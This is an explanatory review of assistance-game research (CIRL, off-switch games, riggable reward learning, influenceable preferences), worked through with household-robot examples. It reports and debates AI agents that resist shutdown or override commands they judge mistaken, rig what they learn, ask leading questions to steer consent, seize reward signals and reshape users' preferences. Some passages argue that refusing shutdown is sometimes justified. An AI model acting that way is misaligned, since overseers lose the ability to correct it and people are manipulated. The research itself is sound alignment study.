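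The person is more likely to give mistaken commands over many rounds because she has to evaluate entire plans, including what the robot will do after each of her possible replies. Freedman and Gleave imagine that she approves a good plan 90% of the time and mistakenly shuts the robot down the other 10%. If she also approved bad plans 10% of the time, her error rate would be slightly higher than the recycling robot tolerates at 95% confidence. Freedman and Gleave expect her error rate to rise as plans get longer. Designers could restore obedience by making the robot believe that she never errs, but it would then also trust her when she mistakenly approved something harmful.

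They suggest asking her to judge only short, simple things. She could approve only plans in which the robot checks with her before every step, and then judge each step as it comes up. In the comments, one reader replied that small actions are not necessarily safe to evaluate. If an AI sends bits over an internet connection and understands their consequences much better than she does, she can't tell which bits to allow. Freedman shared this concern and added that what counts as a single action is arbitrary. The original CIRL paper treats making paperclips as one action, but it could just as well have chosen bending a piece of wire or running a paperclip factory.

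Checking every step also takes a lot of her time. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. If asking reduces the reward, the best robot will sometimes act without asking. At 99% confidence, Ruth's robot gains only 0.2 by deferring, even if she never errs. If a question reduces the reward by 0.5, as in the pie example, the robot will recycle the pile without consulting her.

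They offer no real fix for this, and it isn't obvious that one is needed. A robot that acts without asking may still shut down as soon as somebody tells it to. In the original game, such a robot is indistinguishable from one that has disabled its switch, because both count as acting immediately.

Freedman and Gleave also argue that corrigibility may "fail gracefully". The disobedient robots in their examples typically pause, wait for information or act cautiously, and they are unlikely to carry out a proposal the person has just rejected. This holds in the 100-round game, where the robot drops a and asks about b. The argument is much less convincing for mistaken commands. A recycling robot that is 95% confident it should recycle the papers, and expects Ruth to be wrong 10% of the time, will recycle them even if she objects. In reply to a comment, Freedman clarified that she and Gleave meant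 only that some of these behaviours are close to corrigible, not that CIRL agents are in general.

The same reader thought the post overemphasized human irrationality, which does little damage if the robot knows exactly how the person is irrational. A wrong model of the person, or a prior that leaves out what she really wants, is more dangerous. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had already shown that errors in the robot's set of reward functions can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. The reader also argued that assistance offers only one level of correction. Ruth can correct the robot's beliefs about what she wants, but has no comparable way to correct how it interprets her corrections.

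A newer approach includes the burden on human attention in the game. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, and at the same time a person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She can intervene only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, no increase in autonomy that benefits the agent can make her worse off. The main condition is that a single shared function tracks what each player gains by changing their own behaviour. Asking must also be a burden to the agent.

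One of their experiments is encouraging for cases where the machine is more capable than its overseer. An agent had to cross a grid containing lava, and the simulated human knew nothing about its goal. When she intervened, she picked at random among the moves that avoided immediate danger. The agent still learned to ask when it came near the lava, and the pair finished the task without entering it. The overseer has to recognise danger reliably but doesn't have to be good at the task. However, the guarantee depends on designers setting the rewards and penalties correctly, and assistance was meant to reduce the need to specify such things by hand.

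### What obedience costs

So far, every refused order has counted as a failure. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) calculate what a person gives up if her robot never refuses an order. In their model, she gives an order in each round, and the robot either follows it or does something else. Her orders may be mistaken, but they are also the robot's evidence about θ. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward the robot expects to earn than it would by following every order.

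"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a robot's model is correct and it acts on the posterior mean of θ, the parameters of the person's preferences, its autonomy advantage is never negative. This means that, on average, it serves the person at least as well as a robot that follows every order. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Any robot that does better than one that always obeys must sometimes disobey.

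Suppose Ruth always wants a clear table, but one evening in ten she mistakenly tells the robot to leave the pile. An obedient robot earns 9 per evening on average. A robot that has learned what she wants recycles the pile anyway and earns 10. In the long run, this robot obeys only the orders that are right. The less reliable the person is, the more she eventually gains from the robot's disobedience, though the robot also takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are noisier evidence.

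Now suppose the orders to leave the pile are deliberate. On one evening in ten, the papers include an unpaid bill, and the robot's model cannot represent bills. The robot sees the same record as before, with nine orders to recycle for every order to leave the pile, so it cannot tell from the record which situation it is in. If it overrides the order to leave the pile, it loses 20 on that evening, and its autonomy advantage is −2 per evening instead of +1.

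Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features that determined how good each action was. Robots whose models lacked some of these features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than a robot with the correct model, but eventually reached the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

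A simple model makes a robot disobedient partly because the robot refuses any order that is not best under at least one θ in its model. Suppose Ruth tells her robot to recycle five of the ten sheets. If the robot considers only "clear" and "keep", it will refuse, because recycling all ten is better under "clear" and recycling none is better under "keep".

The paper also recommends maximum-likelihood estimation, though it is not optimal in theory. A *maximum-likelihood* robot ignores its prior and picks the θ that makes the person's orders most probable. It has two properties that the optimal Bayesian robot lacks: it follows her first order if any robot of this general type would, and its choices stay the same if it misjudges β, the person's reliability.

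Milli and colleagues use this early obedience to test whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot follows its first ten orders without question, and for each one it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks a feature, so it goes on obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were. The test would not save Ruth's bill, though. A robot that considers "keep" possible would obey "Leave the pile" even if that order were its only evidence, so each order passes the check.

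### Premises about the robot's reasoning

Neth points out that, even if the person were infallible, the off-switch result would hold only if the robot maximised expected utility and was certain that it would update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers might reasonably want a robot that instead gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when evidence is scarce. Both kinds sometimes prefer not to receive free information.

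The worst-case planner from Ruth's kitchen is an extreme example. It leaves the pile alone without consulting Ruth, because she might mistakenly approve recycling it. This does no harm here, but if doing nothing were the dangerous option, the same reasoning could lead it to act without asking.

Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real machines will approximate it. Neth argues that if a machine assigns any probability to updating incorrectly, it will rationally turn down free information in some situation. This rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often such situations arise. Misleading signals seem the more serious problem in practice, because the hotel example needs an error rate of only about 1.2%, and people often misspeak, lie about what they want or deceive themselves.

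Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. With an error rate of 2%, deferring to the traveller is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because the robot will book the hotel whatever she says. An ideal Bayesian robot is always willing to hear the answer, but may then ignore it.

This weakens one of the main attractions of assistance, that nobody has to write down the correct reward function. Whether the robot obeys now depends on its prior, and Neth suggests that specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. A prior has the advantage that evidence can correct it, but a robot that is confident in a mistaken prior will discount that evidence, including a veto.

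### Whether refusing a mistaken command is a fault

Shah doesn't think it is a flaw that an assistant sometimes refuses to be switched off. If a toddler in a fit of anger wishes its parents were dead, parents who cared only about the toddler's interests would not kill themselves. In the same way, an assistant with a correct model of a person serves her better by ignoring a command she gave by mistake.

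In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's post, Shah also said his 2020 paper hadn't discussed shutdown because he didn't see it as a difference between assistance and reward learning. He argued that the optimal policies for both would tend to avoid being shut down. This is a substantial concession, since people often present willingness to be switched off as a reason to prefer assistance.

In the comments, Gleave took a similar view of obedience. He wouldn't want an assistant to ask for approval before every minor action. He would prefer that it ask only when it is uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated.

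Critics reply that this condition is the difficult part. People need an off switch most when the robot's model is wrong, and a robot with a wrong model can't reliably tell a mistaken command from a correct one. A design that lets the robot refuse therefore has a narrower margin for error. Shah agrees, and he doesn't claim that anyone knows how to specify the model correctly.

In the recycling example, suppose the robot is 95% confident and Ruth is wrong 20% of the time. By its own calculation, the robot should act without her.

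| Actual probability that recycling is good | Robot acts alone | Robot always defers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, as the robot believes | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 4.4 |

If the robot is well calibrated, making it defer loses 1.1 per decision. If it is overconfident and the true figure is 70%, making it defer gains 3.4. Compulsory deference is therefore worthwhile if the chance of this much overconfidence is above about 24%. The robot can't make this calculation itself because its 95% already includes any doubt it can represent, so someone else has to judge how far to trust its model.

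Irreversible actions strengthen the critics' case. Neth borrows an example from Stuart Russell in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and thinks people might veto it by mistake, it goes ahead without asking. A designer can prevent this by requiring the machine to defer even when it calculates that acting is better. But the machine would then defer because of the designer's rule rather than its uncertainty about what people want.

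## Whether the assistant gains by steering what it learns

So far the robot has waited for Ruth's answers and vetoes and treated them as evidence. But it also decides how to word a question, when to ask it and what to show her first, and each choice can change her reply. The robot might therefore gain by getting her to express whichever wish is easiest to satisfy. Laidlaw and colleagues claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's performance depends on the person's true reward and not on her feedback. Whether this holds for a given machine depends on how it turns her replies into beliefs.

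*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traces the danger to a conflict between learning new values and following current ones. An agent about to acquire new values still acts on its current ones, so it has a motive to manipulate which new ones it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) identifies when an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it can gain from such manipulation.

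### Choosing a career by choosing whom to ask

The main example is a child deciding between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer permanently sets the child's reward function. Banking is the easier goal, so the child earns a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and only 1 if it is "doctor".

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent can shift its expected result by its choice of actions. To make this exact, let h be everything that has happened so far and $h_n$ a complete history. After $h_n$, the process gives each reward function a probability, and $e(h_n)$ is the average reward function under those probabilities. The process is unriggable if, for every h, the expected value

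$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(h_n) \mid h, \pi\big]$$

is the same for every policy π. The agent's present estimate then equals the average of its possible later estimates, whatever it does. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

A process is *uninfluenceable*, which is a stricter condition, if some rule assigns each possible world a reward function, or a probability distribution over reward functions, and the process only uses Bayes' rule to infer which world the agent is in. The agent's actions can then reveal its reward function but can't change it.

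The child always handles answers in the same way. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with both answers equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
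| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and asking either of them reveals it. If the child already knows that they disagree, choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career, so the child asks the mother and earns 10.

With separate coin flips, the child can't push the odds either way, but the answers don't reveal any fact about the right career. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", hearing the mother makes the child certain of banking, and hearing the father makes the child certain of medicine. Banking and medicine would both have to be the right career in that world, and no rule can satisfy both requirements.

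Rigging can lead an agent to do something that is bad for every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 from the child's reward, whichever career turns out to be right. A child who knows the parents disagree still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields only 1. Yet asking her lowers the reward from 10 to 9 for a banker and from 1 to 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. For any riggable process, they show how to relabel the reward functions so that the optimal agent does make one.

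One commenter on *why we want unbiased learning processes* found it odd that such an agent knows in advance how its own action will change its estimate. Armstrong agreed that this was a key part of the problem. The designers want the agent to learn from what a person says, but the agent can influence what she says.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded when its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded when its own side loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

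Suppose the agent wins half its games against a good opponent, never draws, and can always lose if it tries. Swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1. The swap changes which reward function goes with which side, but not the average reward function.

By a theorem in the same paper, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same average reward function after every history, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The same behaviour is therefore optimal under both.

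This is only partly reassuring, because the substitute process may use reward functions that nobody intended. For the parents who flip coins, Armstrong and colleagues construct a process that assigns the reward 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor to the world where both would say "banker", and an even mixture of the banker and doctor rewards to worlds where they disagree. After the mother says "banker", the father is still equally likely to give either answer, and averaging the rewards for those two worlds gives exactly the banker reward. The child therefore behaves just like an agent learning about a fixed but strange goal.

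### The child in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid using Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every step, including the last, subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

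The standard agent learns its career from the first parent it visits, and if it visits neither, it gives each career half the weight. It was compared with a *counterfactual* agent, whose career is whatever the mother would say if asked. The mother's answer also counted as the correct one when both agents were scored.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score by its own estimate | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
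|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four combinations, equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer, and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, with either answer equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents disagree, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because only a spoken answer changes its reward function. The counterfactual agent goes directly to the money without asking.

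When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. It can predict their answer, but until it hears the answer, half of its reward still comes from banking. Taking the money is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own estimate and −0.1 by the correct estimate. The agent skips the question because the answer would make its goal harder, whereas an assistant in the earlier sections skipped questions that wouldn't improve its decision.

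### What the person would have said

The counterfactual agent illustrates a general remedy. The designers choose a default policy, and the agent pursues the goal the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. In the gridworld, the default was to walk straight to the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago can't change what was written. If it must instead maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If it must maximise the function people would have written in an hour had they never turned it on, writing its own no longer helps, because that gives it no information about what people would have written.

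The remedy works for any learning process, but the quality of the result depends on the default. The gridworld agent follows the mother because its designers chose a default that visits her, and a default that visited the father would have made his answer the right one. The agent also has to estimate events that never happened. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, expect that it could learn to do this if people's feedback works the same way in the real and the imagined world, but they warn that this may take a lot of computation.

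They also point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the person would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose the default is to stand idle. The robot trims Ruth's hedge and uncovers a nest, and she tells it to stop. If the robot had stood idle, the nest would have stayed hidden and Ruth would not have objected, so the robot may ignore her objection.

The remedy therefore limits what the machine can learn while it works. Armstrong and colleagues accept that people would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They believe a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

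### Why a coherent assistant expects no gain

The standard assistance game avoids rigging without counterfactuals, because θ is fixed before anyone acts and the robot cannot change it. Everitt and colleagues call this *direct learning* and give CIRL as an example. They compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning in a grid where the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can visit the user, who will correct the reward function, or step on tiles that alter it.

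An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds count, then collects both. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to her as soon as possible and then pursues what she wants. It gains nothing from the tiles, since stepping on them wouldn't change what she wants.

The martingale property now follows from probability theory. Suppose the robot takes action a, for instance by asking a question, and Ruth gives reply y. The average of the robot's possible posteriors is

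$$\sum_y P(y \mid a)\,P(\theta \mid y, a) = \sum_y P(\theta, y \mid a) = P(\theta \mid a) = P(\theta)$$

The last step holds because the robot learns nothing about what Ruth wants from its own choice of question. The first step requires the robot to use the same model P to predict her reply and to interpret it.

Suppose Ruth wants either the hedge trimmed or the pond cleaned, and the robot considers these equally likely. The robot is good with hedges but clumsy in water, so doing the job she wants is worth 10 if it's the hedge and only 4 if it's the pond. Doing the wrong job is worth 0. The robot can ask neutrally which job she wants, and she will answer correctly 90% of the time. Or it can ask, "You'd like me to do the hedge, wouldn't you?" Ruth says yes to this 95% of the time, whatever she wants.

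If she answers "hedge" to the neutral question, trimming has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she answers "pond", cleaning has an expected reward of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The two answers are equally likely, so asking the neutral question gives an expected reward of 6.3. Either answer to the leading question leaves the robot's probability that she wants the hedge trimmed at 50%. The robot would then trim the hedge for an expected reward of 5, the same as without asking. A coherent robot therefore asks the neutral question.

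### When prediction and interpretation come apart

Suppose the robot still predicts that Ruth will say yes to the leading question 95% of the time, but interprets her reply as if the question were neutral. A yes then raises its probability for the hedge to 90%, and a no lowers it to 10%. On average, asking the leading question moves the probability from 50% to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, so the martingale property fails. The robot values the leading question at 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 3.6 ≈ 8.7. It would give up as much as 2.4 to ask it instead of the neutral one.

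It actually gets 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 2 = 4.85, which is slightly worse than trimming the hedge without asking her anything.

A robot could end up like this because it can learn only one of the two parts from data. It can improve its predictions of Ruth's replies by observing her. But as Everitt and colleagues note, it never observes θ, so it can't learn how her replies relate to what she wants. The designers have to specify that relation, and the usual Boltzmann model doesn't describe replies that the robot has tampered with. If they leave that model unchanged while the robot gets better at predicting people, the robot also gets better at finding questions whose answers it will misinterpret.

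Shah, replying to Armstrong's 2020 post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, described a machine with two completely separate parts. An *estimator* uses a fixed rule to infer from behaviour what the person wants, and an *actor* with an accurate model of the world chooses actions to maximise the reward the estimator infers. Shah agreed that this actor's best policy is to manipulate the estimator. But he argued that the aim of CIRL is to build a single system that does both jobs, so neither part has information that the other lacks.

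A single system may still have a wrong model of Ruth. For example, a robot might assume that she answers every question correctly 90% of the time, however it words the question, and use this mistaken assumption both to predict and to interpret her replies.

| Robot | Value it expects from the leading question | What the leading question actually earns | Question it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the leading question | 5 | 5 | Neutral |
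| Predicts the yes but takes it at face value | 8.7 | 4.85 | Leading |
| Expects an honest answer to both questions | 6.3 | 4.85 | No preference |

The robot that expects honest answers may still ask the leading question, perhaps because that question is quicker to ask. It then spoils the evidence by accident, and Ruth gets the wrong job just as often as she would from the robot that set out to get a yes. A coherent model doesn't prevent such accidents, but it does remove the robot's reason to look for misleading questions. Removing that reason matters more as the capability gap grows, because a more capable machine that searches for the most favourable reply will find more effective ways to get it.

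However, the robot that expects honest answers should soon notice that it hears a yes to the leading question 95% of the time, although it expects one about half the time. A long dispute between Armstrong and the defenders of CIRL is mainly about what the robot concludes from this.

### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that CIRL agents would be manipulative because their models of people are underspecified. If an agent assumes that people are perfectly rational, and can predict and manipulate them, it can force a person to confirm that she wants whatever is easiest for the agent to provide.

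Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that he could not construct a Bayesian agent that behaved this way. Even if the agent's model wrongly assumed that people always report their wishes correctly, the agent would learn from a statement it had caused only if it didn't recognise its own influence on the statement, and then it would have no reason to exert that influence. He thought the problem could arise only if the designers made the person's values depend on the agent's actions, or told the agent directly how to update without giving it a model of where the evidence comes from.

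The researcher Jessica Taylor tested the argument with a numerical example. An agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving the person heroin is worth +5 if they like it and −5 if they don't. The agent also thinks that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, even after taking the drug. Giving the person heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the agent doesn't do it. It wrongly expects that the person would probably still say they disliked heroin after taking it.

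Taylor then wrote out the kind of agent she thought Armstrong had in mind, with one model for predicting people and another for inferring their wishes. Suppose the predictive model assigns a probability of 1 to the person saying she likes heroin once she has had some, while the other model still treats her statement as 80% reliable. The statement raises the probability that she likes it to about 73%, so the agent now calculates an expected value of about +2.3 for giving her heroin. Taylor objected that this design was inconsistent with the literature on CIRL and that, as far as she knew, nobody had advocated it.

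Armstrong answered that he didn't need two conflicting models. An agent could assume that people always act rationally and still correctly predict that a person would ask for more heroin after being forced to take it. It would conclude that she likes heroin if somebody forces it on her. By the same reasoning, if a gunman orders her to say she is happy, the agent would conclude that she enjoys being threatened.

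### Rewards that depend on the manipulation

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, by Armstrong, sets this out more formally. The robot's first action earns no reward and can be either harmless or manipulative. The person then acts as though she has one goal if the action was manipulative and another if it was harmless. Suppose Ruth wants her pond cleaned, which is worth 4, but after enough pressure from the robot she will behave in every way as if she wanted the hedge trimmed, which would be worth 10. The robot can predict her behaviour in both cases and has to explain both.

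The robot might decide that she is irrational in one of the two cases, but it can't tell which from her behaviour alone, so it needs further assumptions from its designers. Armstrong adds that there would have been no problem if the robot could already recognise its manipulative actions as manipulative.

The robot might instead decide that Ruth is rational and has a compound goal, "hedge if pressed, pond otherwise". Ordinary CIRL rewards depend only on the current state and actions, so Armstrong extends them to cover whole histories. The robot can then be certain of this goal from the start, so its beliefs never change and, by the formal definition, it isn't rigging anything. It still presses her, because doing so earns 10 rather than 4.

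Armstrong finds three faults in this explanation:

- It is false, since Ruth knows what she wants and has no such compound goal.
- The robot is still choosing her goal in practice, even though in theory it is only learning about it.
- Her behaviour can't settle how much each half of the compound is worth. If the robot multiplied the "hedge if pressed" half by 0.3, pressing her would be worth 3 and it would leave her alone, but it would predict exactly the same behaviour from her.

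He considered using the last fault to correct the second, by scaling the two halves so that neither is more attractive. But the robot would first have to recognise which rewards are compound, and almost any reward can be rewritten as a compound one. Ruth might also help beforehand, for instance by telling the robot not to pressure her, but she would need to know that it might try.

One commenter replied that CIRL may not be flexible enough to represent manipulation. Both players can see the game's state, so it doesn't include Ruth's state of mind, and modelling pressure would require a hidden mental state that the robot can change. Another commenter considered these failings minor and asked how an AI could be expected to work out what a person wants if she can't. Armstrong answered that he saw the issue as fundamental.

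A related ambiguity affects agents that learn from reward signals. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) imagine people sending a large reward to show that something has satisfied them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. That conclusion gives the agent a reason to take control of the signal.

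### What the two sides agreed on

In his 2020 post, Armstrong argued that giving an AI a prior over human preferences achieves little until someone specifies how to update it. The usual CIRL assumption, that people know their own reward and pursue it with occasional random errors, is false and leads the AI to wrong conclusions. Shah replied that an AI following the optimal policy for an assistance game with mistaken assumptions might give a person heroin to find out whether she liked it, decide that she did, and keep supplying it. But it would not give her heroin *in order to* make itself believe she liked it.

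This distinction matters to designers because the two failures need different repairs, though it may be little comfort to someone harmed by such a machine. An agent that deliberately misleads its own estimator needs a single model for both prediction and interpretation, while one that misreads people needs a better model of them, which is much harder to provide.

In a follow-up, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong illustrated how much context such a model needs. A diner who keeps returning to a restaurant for its Sichuan hot pot probably likes the dish, but his visits are much weaker evidence of that if he owes money to the mobster who runs the place. Armstrong also argued that coherence can make the problem worse. Once a Bayesian agent predicts that people would ask for more heroin after a forced dose, it has to find a reward function that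 explains this, even if it never gives anyone the drug. A cruder agent could instead have a rule to ignore anything people say under duress.

Shah replied that he meant only that an optimal policy for an assistance game will not rig the learning process relative to that game's prior. If the prior or the update rule is bad, the agent may still behave badly, but for other reasons. Armstrong agreed and added that many processes that look like a prior with an update rule can still be rigged, such as one that starts at 50–50 between "cake" and "death" and updates on whatever the programmer says.

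That example is riggable if the programmer's word *makes* one of the two the right goal, as the parents' answers do for the child. It is not riggable if her word is evidence of what she already wanted and the AI models how its own behaviour affects what she says. Laidlaw and colleagues' claim is therefore correct for deception meant only to change what the assistant itself believes about θ.

### Other reasons to want a particular answer

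A coherent assistant may still have other reasons to influence the person. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a direct learner's only reason to influence the person's feedback is to make it more informative. This can also be harmful, as in their example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. In the garden example, a question that Ruth answers correctly with probability q is worth 7q, as long as her answer decides the job. If relentless questioning raised q from 0.9 to 0.99, the robot would gain 0.63, unless its reward function gave enough weight to her distress. Everitt and colleagues' result also doesn't rule out hiding facts from the person, and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that even an assistant that shares the person's goals must sometimes do so.

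One condition is that her feedback must not directly affect the rest of the world. Giving permission breaks this condition. In Armstrong's example, an AI knows an operation would help a patient but may not operate without consent, so it tries to persuade the patient to agree.

Suppose the garden robot is 95% sure that Ruth wants the hedge trimmed. Its designers require it to ask first, trim the hedge only if she chooses that, and otherwise clean the pond. The robot knows it will learn nothing from her answer to the leading question. The neutral question is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 4 ≈ 8.7. The leading question is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 4 ≈ 9.0, because Ruth is more likely to give the permission the robot needs. The robot therefore asks the leading question, and would do so whenever it was more than about 87% sure.

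Without the rule, the robot would trim the hedge and expect 9.5. Requiring the robot to defer to Ruth protects her if it is overconfident, but also gives it a reason to influence her decision. Designers who require a robot to get permission therefore also have to restrict how it may ask.

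## When the assistant can change what the person wants

The garden robot's leading question changed Ruth's answer, but she still wanted her pond cleaned. Suppose the robot instead shows her pictures of neat hedges every morning for a month, until she wants the hedge trimmed and no longer cares about the pond. Trimming the hedge is now worth 10 to her, while cleaning the pond would have been worth only 4 before. If the robot is scored on how well it serves whatever Ruth wants at the time, it scores higher by changing what she wants than by cleaning the pond when she wanted that.

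### Why assistance games hold θ still

The standard definitions hold θ constant, which rules out the assistant changing what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell et al. made this assumption in CIRL, and Laidlaw et al. and Lazarski and Fisac keep it.

A fixed θ gives the robot something definite to learn. The proof that a coherent robot can't expect to shift its own estimate also depends on a fixed θ, because it assumes P(θ | a) = P(θ). If a month of pictures changes what Ruth wants, that equation is false. A better model of her doesn't help, because the robot already predicts correctly that she will want the hedge trimmed.

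Preferences that drift over time are easier to handle than preferences that change in response to the machine. The guarantees that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove for drifting preferences fail if an adversary can pick each new preference after seeing how the person and assistant have played so far. In one of their games, the person has three possible preferences but only two signals, and the pair scores 1 whenever the assistant guesses the preference correctly. With hindsight, some fixed code would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. The adversary can keep the pair's average score at one-half, which is at least 1/6 per round worse, however long they play. Proofs about drifting preferences therefore don't cover Ruth's case, but she isn't an adversary, so this result doesn't prove that her robot would do badly.

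### A decision model with moving preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the machine's action move θ as well as the world:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

They call this a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. Here θ stands for the person's whole "cognitive state", including beliefs and moods, because current reward-learning methods can't separate these from preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, which can rate any event, including one that happens while the person is in a different state. For example, Ruth can have an opinion today about what the robot should do next year, when she may want something else.

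The model assumes that the machine already knows all of these reward functions and how its actions change them, so more learning wouldn't solve the remaining problem of deciding whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step (say, a day) whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a believer by the next day, and a day without them reverses the change.

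| Bob's rating of the day | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| System shows conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| System shows none | +10 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system plans for five days.

| Whose ratings count | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | 5 × 10 = 50 | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 |
| Bob's at the start | 50 | 5 × (−100) = −500 |
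| Bob's at the end | 50 | 5 × 100 = 500 |

If we score each day by Bob's preferences on that day, the best plan is to accept one bad day and convert him. An assistance game has the same objective if designers replace θ in the shared reward with its current value θₜ. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time already have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

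Over H days, never showing the theories yields a total reward of 10H and always showing them yields 100H − 200, so converting the person gives the higher total when H is at least 3. A designer could stop the system from planning that far ahead, but a system that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait, which increases engagement today and makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that plans further can take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues also prove that when a change is permanent and makes a higher average reward possible afterwards, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

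### Whose judgement should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, testing them on Bob's case and on one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the adapted case, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would dislike being a poet once he was living as one.

| Whose ratings count | What the system does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
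|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Those he would have had at each moment without the machine | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
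| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Those of one state that the designer privileges | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |
| Those of every state he could reach, all of which must approve | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Using the final ratings gives the machine the most freedom to change what the person wants, because the person's earlier objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, in which people rate finished responses and a model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

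Using the initial ratings resembles fixed reward learning, and it protects Bob if the designers learned his reward while he was in his natural state. If they learned it while he was a believer, the system keeps him one and would convert him again if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his reward later may not help, because a believer will ask for more of the same. Derek's case is stranger, because the system serves his original ambition by changing him so that he no longer has it.

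The objective in the last row, the paper's own proposal, allows a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as a machine that does nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. In both cases, it avoids harm only by doing nothing. Forbidding all influence has the same drawback, and would defeat much of the purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

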